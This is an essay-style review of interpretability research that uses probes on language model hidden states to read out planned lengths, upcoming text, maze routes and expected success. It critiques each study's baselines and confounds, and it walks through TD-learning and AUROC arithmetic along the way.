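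Dong and colleagues report the opposite for length. When they asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and the tuned models' estimates were only slightly better. The probe did far better, but only the probe had been trained on examples of prompts and response lengths. A fairer comparison would train the model on the same examples to report the length of its responses.

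Dong and colleagues also used probes to track two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end, which they interpret as a shift from planning to word-by-word writing and back. However, the probes had been trained in the earlier experiments on states at the end of the prompt. Mid-sentence states may encode the same information along different directions, so the probes could do worse there even if the model was planning just as much.

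### The next tokens and the next paragraph

To predict the text itself, Xu and colleagues built a readout called Tele-Lens, which combines a trained probe with the model's own output map. For a token $\delta$ places ahead, it adds a learned vector $e_\delta$ to the hidden state, passes the sum through a narrow bottleneck, and applies the unaltered output matrix $U$:

$$\tilde h = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde h\,U^\top)$$

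GeLU is a simple nonlinear function. The trained matrices $A$ and $B$ compress the state to 256 numbers and then expand it, which limits the probe's capacity. Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the five most probable.

In the smaller model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined, most of all on tests of knowledge. The probe predicted further ahead, up to the limit of eight tokens, only in regularly structured tasks such as Parity and Cycle. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, especially on those structured tasks. Training had given the smaller model a recognisable pattern for solving them, which makes its text predictable several tokens ahead. The probe's success at longer range is therefore best read as a result of this predictability. A predictor given only the last few words could test this, and should do nearly as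 well as the probe if the pattern is responsible.

Exact tokens are a poor target over longer stretches of text because the same content can be worded in many ways. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) compared whole paragraphs instead. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate roughly a million texts and recorded its hidden states at the blank line before each paragraph. They then tried to reconstruct the paragraph from those states in two ways.

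In the first method, which requires no training, the researchers copied the states from all layers into a fresh run of the model whose prompt was only a blank line, then let it write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the last 12 of the model's 28 layers to the 1,024 numbers that another system, SONAR, uses to represent a passage of text. SONAR then turned the predicted numbers back into words. The researchers scored the results by the similarity of text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and had a language model grade the match in subject and detail.

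| Reconstruction | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Model rewrites the paragraph with the full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A model given only a blank line scored 0.20 for similarity and wrote about a related subject 4% of the time. Adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised its similarity score to 0.50. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore estimate that the states hold about as much information as five tokens of future text.

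Much of that may reflect the topic, since the prompts named a title and the subjects to cover, and the earlier paragraphs were about the same things. One real paragraph described a poetry conference held in Toronto in 2015. The linear map produced a prestigious poetry conference held in Cologne in 2019, while the copied states produced a form letter about a conference, with the year, place and field left blank. Both outputs matched the kind of paragraph, and the linear map's also matched the subject, but a reader could guess both from the rest of the text. None of the baselines isolates the effect of topic, because the blank prompt lacks the topic and the rewriting model is given everything. It would be useful to also score a different paragraph from the same text, or to predict the next paragraph from the previous one with an equally simple map.

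Results were weaker for decoding the outline of a whole document from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases and had even minimal overlap in details in only 24%. Pochinkov and colleagues lean towards thinking that a model this small doesn't plan whole documents. But the prompt had already stated the title and topics, so the readout missed information that the model had just read, and it could have missed an outline too.

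The same paper also examines when information about the next paragraph appears, using 20 pairs of topics and Google's Gemma-2-9B. States were copied into an empty context, and the text the model then generated was compared with the original second paragraph. The similarity was 0.12 for states from just before the blank line between paragraphs, 0.48 for states at the blank line, and 0.65 for states after it. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model plans a paragraph only when it reaches it. That may be right, but a state copied from the middle of a sentence will tend to make the model finish that sentence, so information about the next topic could be present without appearing in the text.

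### Decoding a route all at once

A route through a maze is easier to score than a paragraph, but a decoder that can infer the map from the hidden states might compute the route itself rather than extract one the model had planned. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed their decoder to make this harder.

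Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as their agent. It moved up, down, left or right through square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, with the full map in the prompt, and wrote out reasoning before each move. They recorded its hidden states at layers 7, 15 and 23, both at the last three tokens before the reasoning began and at the last three tokens after it ended, just before the model output its first move.

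They first tested whether these states contain a map of the grid. An MLP probe took a state from layer 15 and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. On 11×11 grids, it classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually placed the agent and the goal in the right area but marked several cells for each. Overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

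Next came the plan, meaning up to ten moves that the agent went on to make. The usual kind of decoder predicts one move at a time and receives the earlier moves as input:

$$q(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(a_t \mid h, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Such a decoder can learn that agents seldom turn back and often keep going straight. Given a first move, it could then produce a plausible route even if the hidden state contained nothing about the later ones. Arghal and colleagues used a decoder that predicts all the moves at once:

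$$q(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(a_t \mid h)$$

It has a separate learned query for each of the ten moves, and each query draws on the same three hidden states. It predicts each move without using its other predictions, so it has to get any later move from the states. The researchers trained versions with 1, 2 and 4 layers on 3,000 routes and tested them on 300. They measured the share of routes for which the first $N$ predicted moves were all correct.

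| Two-layer decoder | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First five moves correct | 7.3% | lower |

The states after the reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, while the states before it gave better predictions for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the route to the immediate choice. The evidence for a broader picture before the reasoning is thin because it rests on few routes. Of the 300 routes, 7.3% is about 22, and the 3.8% that the decoder got right for seven moves is about 11.

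Arghal and colleagues also compared decoders of different sizes. They argue that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, a larger one should do consistently better, but the four-layer version did not consistently beat the smaller ones. With 3,000 training routes, however, a larger decoder could also have done worse by overfitting. The one-layer decoder got 45.5% of first moves right before the reasoning and 50.6% after it, but its accuracy fell rapidly on longer sequences. That could mean that multi-step plans are harder to extract, as Arghal and colleagues believe, or that a second layer helps the decoder work out a route.

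Predicting all the moves at once therefore limits the decoder without ruling such work out. Every query can still use the rough positions of the agent and the goal. Even a decoder that knew only the first move could repeat it in every slot. If agents kept their direction 65% of the time, an invented but not absurd figure, five copies of the first move would be right in

$$0.415 \times 0.65^4 \approx 0.074$$

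or 7.4% of cases, about the same as the decoder's 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues compare it with random guessing, which gets five moves right with a probability of $0.25^5$, or 0.1%. That baseline ignores both the direction of the goal and the habit of going straight.

The prompt is a much stronger baseline, because it contains the map needed to compute a shortest path. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of the agent's moves lay on a shortest path in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the map decoded from its hidden states, so the prompt predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. Both figures count any of several equally good moves as correct, so they can't be compared directly with the decoder's 66.5%.

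The set-up also makes it doubtful that the decoded moves formed a plan that the agent carried out. The model chose each move in a fresh call, whose prompt showed the current grid but not the earlier reasoning. A route held in the hidden states during the first call could affect later calls only through the first move. Even if the model did work out a route in advance, the fifth move was predictable at the start mainly because the map and the goal stayed the same.

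Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the next move by patching. They moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became best, then copied states from the altered run into the original one, or the reverse. Patching any one of the three layers never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers together always did. Changing the information that a probe could read from a single layer was therefore not enough to change the model's choice.

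### Middle layers compared with the last

Several of these studies trained similar probes at different depths, so their results can be set side by side.

| Study | Target | Best layers | Towards the end of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Length and number of steps | Middle | Partly declines |
| Dong and colleagues | Animal and chosen option | Later | No general decline |
| Dong and colleagues | Correctness | All but the first few | About as good |
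| Xu and colleagues | Final answer | Between the middle and the last | Lower at the last layer |
| Arghal and colleagues | Map of the grid | Layer 15 | Lower at layer 23 |

Men and colleagues also located future decisions in the middle and upper layers. Middle layers most clearly outperform the final layers in probes for length, final answers and maps. The map is a fact about the prompt, not a plan, and its peak in the middle layers fits the general advantage of those layers that Skean and colleagues found. This general advantage could also explain the peaks for length and final answers, unless probes for the prompt's subject peak at other layers or less sharply. Arghal and colleagues compared layers only for the map, so their results don't show whether middle layers encode more of the route than the final layers do.

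The last layer also encodes information about upcoming tokens. Xu and colleagues got their main results on upcoming tokens from the last layer of the smaller model, including the results on predicting tokens far ahead in structured tasks.

Pochinkov and colleagues located the signal for the next paragraph at 60% to 80% of the network's depth. They asked a 42-layer model to write one paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either a kidney disease or monster trucks. At the blank line between the paragraphs, they combined the lower layers' states from one version with the upper layers' states from the other, let the model continue from an otherwise empty context, and noted which topic it wrote about. The changes in similarity were below 0.05 as the boundary moved through the first 25 layers, 0.15 to 0.25 between layers 25 and 35, and about a further 0.1 at the output.

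This test shows more than a probe can because it alters the states, and the copied states did steer the text that followed. But it used only one pair of topics, and the prompt had named both, so the layers carried information about which of two requested subjects came next. It is also a poor test of the last layer, because that layer's state at the blank line can affect only the first token of the new paragraph, however much information it contains about the rest.

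## Probes for expected success and reward

A value probe predicts an outcome, such as whether a model will answer a question correctly or an agent will finish its task. Researchers have used such probes to stop a model's reasoning early and to replace the second large model that some kinds of reinforcement learning need. But a probe can score well just by recognising hard questions, without any information about how the current attempt is going.

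### Training on outcomes

The simplest method is regression on the final reward. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state after $t$ steps of a response, and let $R$ be 1 if the response turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The researcher fits a probe $\hat V$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R - \hat V(h_t)\big)^2$$

averaged over many responses. Each target is 0 or 1, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the share of responses that succeed from that state. The probe therefore estimates the state value, with the language model itself as the policy.

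Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the probe's own next prediction as the target. The gap between the two predictions is the TD error:

$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - \hat V(h_T)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less. The standard update holds the later prediction fixed and moves the earlier one part of the way towards it, with a step size $\alpha$:

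$$\hat V(h_t) \leftarrow \hat V(h_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Suppose a response has three steps, every prediction starts at 0.5, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The model then gives the same correct response three times.

| Correct responses so far | $\hat V(h_1)$ | $\hat V(h_2)$ | $\hat V(h_3)$ | Regression on $R$, every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
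| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

After the first response, only the last state has a non-zero error, $1 - 0.5$. After the second, the estimate for $h_2$ moves towards the 0.75 that the estimate for $h_3$ had reached, and the estimate for $h_1$ starts to move only after the third. TD learning is slower here, but it lets a state's estimate draw on what the probe has learned from other responses about the states that follow it.

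A positive temporal difference (TD) error marks a step that improved the chance of success. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) found features in Llama 3 70B that tracked TD errors while the model solved simple reward-learning tasks in its prompt, which listed the rewards. The later studies test for information about success on ordinary problems, where the model sees no reward as it works.

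### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example of how task difficulty can inflate a predictor's score. A coding agent attempted two tasks from the Django software project ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts themselves and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs.

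AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance. The ten failures and ten successes here make 100 pairs. The predictor gets 81 right, by ranking nine failures on the hard task above nine successes on the easy one. It gets one pair wrong and ties on the 18 pairs that come from a single task:

$$\frac{81 + 18/2}{100} = 0.90$$

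Within either task its AUROC is exactly 0.5, so it cannot tell which run will fail.

Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks have far fewer same-task pairs. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks or different models. If 0.07% of pairs share a task, improving from chance to perfect ranking on those pairs raises the total AUROC by only 0.00035. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. A probe with a high AUROC on pooled runs may therefore be tracking how each attempt is going, or it may only be recognising hard tasks.

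Comparing only attempts by the same model at the same task avoids this problem. In that comparison, monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, and probes on hidden states were also weak. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping bad runs early helped only once the same-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

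Run length is an obvious baseline for such a monitor, but its relation to success also depends on how runs are grouped. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding runs, in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent. The relation often reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task. A length baseline must therefore group runs the same way as the probe it is meant to check.

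### Success before the first word

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. That state is the same for every attempt at a question, so the probe can only learn how hard the question is for the model, which may differ from how hard it is for people.

To compare the two, they used questions from school mathematics competitions, with difficulty scores based on students' results. In two Qwen maths models and GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. The correlation for the model's own success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64. But on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did, so the states carry some information about which questions this particular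 model tends to get wrong.

Simple baselines explain part of the result. A linear model using word frequencies reached correlations of 0.25 to 0.47 with the success rate, and question length reached 0.19 to 0.30. The hidden-state probe's correlation was 0.15 to 0.19 higher than the word-frequency model's for every language model tested. A harder test would use a different language model's hidden states as the baseline, which could capture what makes a question hard in general.

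Predictions of whether GPT-OSS-20B would answer correctly got worse when it reasoned for longer. The AUROC rows below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The model counts as correct if the most common of its five answers is correct. The last two rows are for the competition questions.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
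| AUROC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, MLP probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, word frequencies | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with success rate, linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with success rate, MLP probe | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

At high effort, the MLP probe recovered much of the AUROC that the linear probe had lost. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the states but makes it less linear. I doubt these numbers can support that. One of the three benchmarks, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions, and at high effort the model got all but two of them right (93.3%). So a third of the average AUROC depends on where the probe ranks the two it got wrong, and moving one of them past half of the successes changes the average by about 0.08.

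The MLP probe's performance at predicting the success rate fell even more than the linear probe's. This is also weak evidence, because the probe had only 640 training questions and each success rate was estimated from five attempts. The linear probe declined more regularly, but the word-frequency baseline also fell. Part of the decline is therefore unrelated to the hidden states and occurs because, when the model gets nearly everything right, its few failures are harder to predict from the question.

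For some purposes, a probe only needs to predict difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose one of five model settings for each question, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On the MATH benchmark, this method matched the strongest setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked how much of a hidden state a value probe needs. They trained an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units by TD learning, with the correctness of the final answer as the reward. They then ranked the individual numbers in the hidden state, which they call "neurons", by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and removed the lowest-ranked first.

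In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe predicted success about as well with 1% of the neurons, or about 50 per layer, as with all of them. The same was true in other layers, in Llama and Phi models, and on coding and instruction-following tasks. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call the neurons in this small subset "value neurons".

The probe's score stays level under pruning, but it isn't high even before pruning. The researchers measured it at the end of the question, where the state again reflects only difficulty. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. On the mathematics benchmark, the value neurons beat question length by only 0.03, and for the smallest model, question length did better on both benchmarks. The researchers also chose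 the best pruning level for the value neurons, which gave them an advantage. A few neurons that reflect a question's length and subject might do nearly as well.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou argue that TD learning guards against this, because a probe trained directly on the final reward can rely on fixed properties of the question. However, the loss they write down, the sum of squared TD errors, doesn't rule out such a probe. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and its first step settles the outcome. A probe that follows the attempt predicts 0.5 at the start and then 1 or 0. A probe that reads only difficulty predicts 0.5 throughout. With $\gamma = 1$ the losses are

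$$(\pm 0.5)^2 + 0^2 = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0^2 + (\pm 0.5)^2 = 0.25$$

so the loss gives no reason to prefer the first probe. The standard update, which holds the later prediction fixed, would correct the second one.

In an ablation test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%. Wanda, in the last column, is a standard method for identifying a network's most important parts.

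| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons chosen by Wanda zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The model clearly depends on these neurons for mathematics, but not necessarily because they encode an estimate of its own success. A model that lost such an estimate might stop too soon or leave mistakes uncorrected, but it should still solve easy problems, and in the layer 5 test the model solved almost none. The neurons probably carry other information needed for mathematics.

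Zeroing the layer-2 neurons lowered accuracy by 38 to 40 points on two mathematics benchmarks and by 16 points on a science test. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou interpret this as evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. But factual questions also have right and wrong answers, and the probe used to select the neurons was trained only on mathematics, so the results are equally consistent with neurons that matter for working through a problem.

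In a useful control, zeroing neurons selected with a probe for the next token did no harm. A closer control would select neurons with a probe for the question's length or topic. The paper describes the interventions as preliminary and leaves open whether different training responses would yield the same neurons, and whether the selected neurons are simply those with large activations. Zeroing the neurons with the largest activations in layer 2 did almost no damage, which is some evidence against the second possibility.

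### A critic inside the model

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The raw scores make for noisy updates, so most methods subtract a baseline $b(x)$ that depends on the question $x$:

$$A = R - b(x)$$

If the model solves a question 90% of the time and the baseline is 0.9, a right answer counts for only 0.1 and a wrong one for −0.9. The baseline should therefore be close to the question's value, which is its difficulty for the current model. A probe used to estimate this baseline is supposed to predict difficulty, so difficulty is not a confound here.

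The established method PPO learns the baseline with a critic, usually a second model as large as the first. GRPO, another established method, has the model answer each question several times and averages the scores, which leaves room for fewer different questions in each batch. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the critic and the repeated answers with a linear probe. On Qwen3-4B, the probe reads layer 19, averaged over the last ten tokens of the question and the last ten of the reasoning. It also takes three measures of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens.

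The model answers each question twice, and the probe uses the hidden states from one attempt to set the baseline for the other. A baseline that depended on the answer being scored would bias the training. When Choi and colleagues let each attempt set its own baseline, the trained model averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

The first experiment tested prediction alone, comparing the probe with a critic as large as the model. For Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.870 with the average score over eight attempts, compared with 0.676 for the critic's. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including some with the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

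The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The critic's input was only the question, while the probe's also included an attempt at it. Training the critic also meant fitting billions of parameters to 4,096 examples, which went badly in some cases, with a correlation of only 0.056 on one coding dataset. So the result shows that a readout that needs little compute is enough, but it doesn't show that the model's states hold anything a second model couldn't learn.

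In full training runs the differences were smaller. These are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Baseline used in training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight attempts (DAPO, a refinement of GRPO) | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| The score of one other attempt (RLOO) | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| Full-size critic (PPO) | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The probe scored less than a point higher than PPO on both models, though PPO did better in several subject areas. The main gain is efficiency. Choi and colleagues say that a full-size critic roughly doubles the memory and computation that training needs, while the probe reuses hidden states that training computes anyway.

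### Judging an answer in progress

Probes that read a model's state partway through a response could, in principle, detect how well the attempt is going. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested this on models that write long chains of thought. These models often reach an answer, write "wait", and then check the answer or try another approach. The researchers split the reasoning at words like "wait", had another model judge each intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right. The probe read the last layer at the final token of each segment.

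On the benchmarks they were trained on, the probes mostly had an AUROC above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. A linear probe was often enough. On an 8-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well between two mathematics benchmarks, but a probe trained on the easier one scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them.

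Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning as soon as it reached an answer that scored above a set threshold. On the MATH benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a stricter threshold, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

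They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information. The saving is real, but it doesn't require the probe to judge answers. A probe that recognised only easy questions would stop the model at its first answer to those and let it continue on the hard ones, which could also beat a fixed rule. Comparing the probe's scores for right and wrong intermediate answers to the same question would settle whether it judges correctness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Bulut showing that pooled scores for chains of thought like these can largely reflect problem difficulty.

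Zhang and colleagues also probed earlier points in each segment, before the model had stated its answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the midpoint and 79% at the answer. Although the question stays the same throughout, this increase need not reflect information specific to the attempt, because an attempt also reveals the question's difficulty as it proceeds. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, states from the reasoning predicted a question's average score much better than states from the question itself, even though that average came from other attempts. About 77% of the intermediate answers in Zhang and colleagues' dataset were right, so always predicting "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe was at the answer.

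The best evidence that the model encodes information about the attempt comes from a second kind of probe in the study by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou. This probe predicts TD errors instead of values, where the TD error is the change in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next. They estimated that chance at the end of each paragraph by letting the model finish the solution several times from there, and trained the probe on paragraphs where it rose or fell by more than 0.3. They called the neurons this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward.

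The probe then guided new solutions by choosing one of four candidate paragraphs that the model wrote at each step. All four belonged to the same question, so the question's difficulty could not help the probe choose among them. Averaged over three models, accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be right. A probe trained on one benchmark also helped on another, where accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random choice.

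Hidden states probably carry some information about whether a particular step helped, but only a modest amount. The correlation between predicted and estimated TD errors averaged only 0.28 over the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. The probe may also rely on something visible in the paragraph, such as a completed calculation. Comparing the probe with a scorer trained the same way on the text alone would show how much the hidden states add.

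### Layers and outputs

Middle layers have no clear advantage in these results. Choi and colleagues tested every second layer of Qwen3-4B from 1 to 35. The correlation with the average score was 0.807 at layer 1, 0.834 at layer 19 and 0.827 at layer 35, and the smallest average error was at layer 33. Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes tended to improve with depth in two Qwen maths models. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (2026) reports that the last layer was best for one signal of this kind and a middle layer for another. The best layer seems to depend on the signal, and the last layer often works as well as any other.

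Much of the information is in the output probabilities too. Choi and colleagues' critic also took as input the average entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model was about each next token. Entropy alone predicted a question's average score less well than the reasoning states did, but much better than the states at the end of the question. A model trained with entropy alone as the input to the baseline averaged 46.3% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.7% using only reasoning states and 25.8% before training.

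The output at a single position is much less informative. In tests by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, the probability of the most likely first token predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. A value probe at the end of a question can therefore predict success better than this probability, but the output probabilities over a whole response can be used to recover much of what the hidden states reveal about difficulty.

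## When the probe is right and the model's choice is wrong

A value probe is most interesting when the model chooses badly. If a probe on the hidden state identifies the better action but the model takes the worse one, the model may have encoded the information without using it. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation and tested for it in language model agents. Their probes compare actions within a single situation, so they can't score well just by detecting which tasks are hard, as probes for expected success can.

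### The two environments

The agents were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. In Grid, the 5×5 map, an agent sees only the four cells next to it, but the prompt lists every free cell and obstacle it has seen so far. The agent has 24 steps to reach the goal. GPT-OSS succeeded in 54.57% of episodes and the 32B Qwen model in 58.14%. The 7B model, which rarely succeeded, got stuck in a back-and-forth loop in 81.2% of its episodes.

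As before, the value of a move is minus the number of steps left to the goal after it, and unseen cells count as free. In one episode, the agent is at (1,1), the goal is at (1,4), and the agent has just seen an obstacle in its way at (1,2). Moving left or right leaves four steps. Moving down leaves six, because the agent must still get around the obstacle. The Manhattan distance, which counts rows and columns and ignores obstacles, is four after any of these moves and two after the impossible move up. Luo and colleagues used the Manhattan distance as their baseline in Grid.

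In WebShop, the agent gets a request for a product, such as a dual-band streaming player with a quad-core processor for under $340. It searches, clicks on products and may buy one within 15 steps. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the request. Because the value of a click comes from 40 of the model's own continuations, it includes the risk that the model never buys anything. That risk is large for the 32B model, which made a purchase in only 51.5% of episodes.

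For Grid, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on 1,200 maps to predict the values of the four moves from the hidden state at the last prompt token. For WebShop, they took the hidden states at the product codes in the prompt's list of allowed clicks and trained a linear classifier on the difference between two products' states to predict which product had the higher value. They recorded all the states before the model wrote anything. GPT-OSS writes some reasoning before it acts, so its probe measures an earlier stage of the decision than the choice of action.

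### Crossing the probe with the choice

For each decision, Luo and colleagues checked whether the probe was right and whether the agent's most probable action was right. The table gives the share of decisions in each of the four resulting categories. Three entries in the "only the choice right" column, for the two Qwen models in Grid and the 32B model in WebShop, were calculated by subtracting the other three categories from 100%.

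| Environment and model | Both right | Only the choice right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

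For the 7B model in Grid, the probe was right in 97.9% of states and the agent in 41.4%. Both were right in 39.6% of states, only the probe in 58.3%, and only the agent in 1.8%.

That last figure is less informative than it looks, because a probe that is right in 97.9% of states will be right almost everywhere, including where the agent errs. The agent erred in 58.6% of states. If its errors had nothing to do with the probe's, the expected share of states where only the probe is right would be

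$$0.979 \times 0.586 \approx 0.574$$

or 57.4%, close to the observed 58.3%. A shortest-path program would produce nearly the same row of the table, and nobody would credit the language model with its answers. The row therefore matters only if the probe reads values that the model had worked out.

Looping may also inflate the 58.3% figure. An agent that moves back and forth between two cells repeatedly faces nearly the same decision, and each repetition can add another state in which the probe is right and the agent is wrong. Counting each repeated mistake only once could give a quite different figure.

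The WebShop rows are more informative about the relation between probe and choice, because the probe makes enough mistakes there to compare with the agent's. If the agent's choices depended even loosely on the value that the probe reads, both would tend to go wrong when that value was mistaken, so the probe should be less accurate where the agent erred. For the 7B model, the probe was right in 85.6% of the cases where the agent chose badly and 83.0% of those where it chose well. For GPT-OSS the figures were 88.8% and 77.0%, and for the 32B model 79.4% and 81.0%. The expected pattern is absent in the first two models and barely present in the third.

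This supports the view that the agents don't use the information. But it also fits a less interesting explanation, in which the model never estimates the value of a click and the probe computes one from product features in the hidden state.

In WebShop, the agents themselves chose the better product in only 48.7%, 55.2% and 49.9% of cases, about as often as if they had picked between two products at random. This is partly because of how Luo and colleagues selected the cases. They sampled 48 actions from the model on each page and kept the page only if the samples included a product other than the model's first choice. This excluded pages where the model always clicked the same product, which probably include the easiest choices.

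### Distances or just a map

In Grid, the probe might compute the distances itself from a map that the model has encoded. Both models do encode such a map. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to label each of the 25 cells as free, blocked or unseen, and the probes were right for 97.89% of cells in the 32B model and 96.28% in GPT-OSS. Always guessing the most common label for each position would have been right for about 61%.

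A linear probe can't generally compute distances from a map, though. An obstacle directly between the agent and the goal adds two steps, but the same obstacle often adds none when the goal lies diagonally, because another route is just as short. A weighted sum of separate facts about the cells can't generally represent this dependence on where the agent and the goal are. If the hidden state held only those facts, the probe should fail on many detours.

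Luo and colleagues checked this with a second probe, which used a single hidden state to predict the distance to the goal from every cell on the map. They focused on cells where known obstacles make the real distance longer than the Manhattan distance, and there the probe's average error was far smaller than the baseline's.

However, the baseline is very weak there. On a square grid, the routes between any two cells all have an even number of steps or all have an odd number, so a detour adds at least two. The Manhattan distance is therefore off by at least two on every cell in this test. Where the detour adds exactly two steps, a predictor that added one to every Manhattan distance would halve the error without locating any obstacles.

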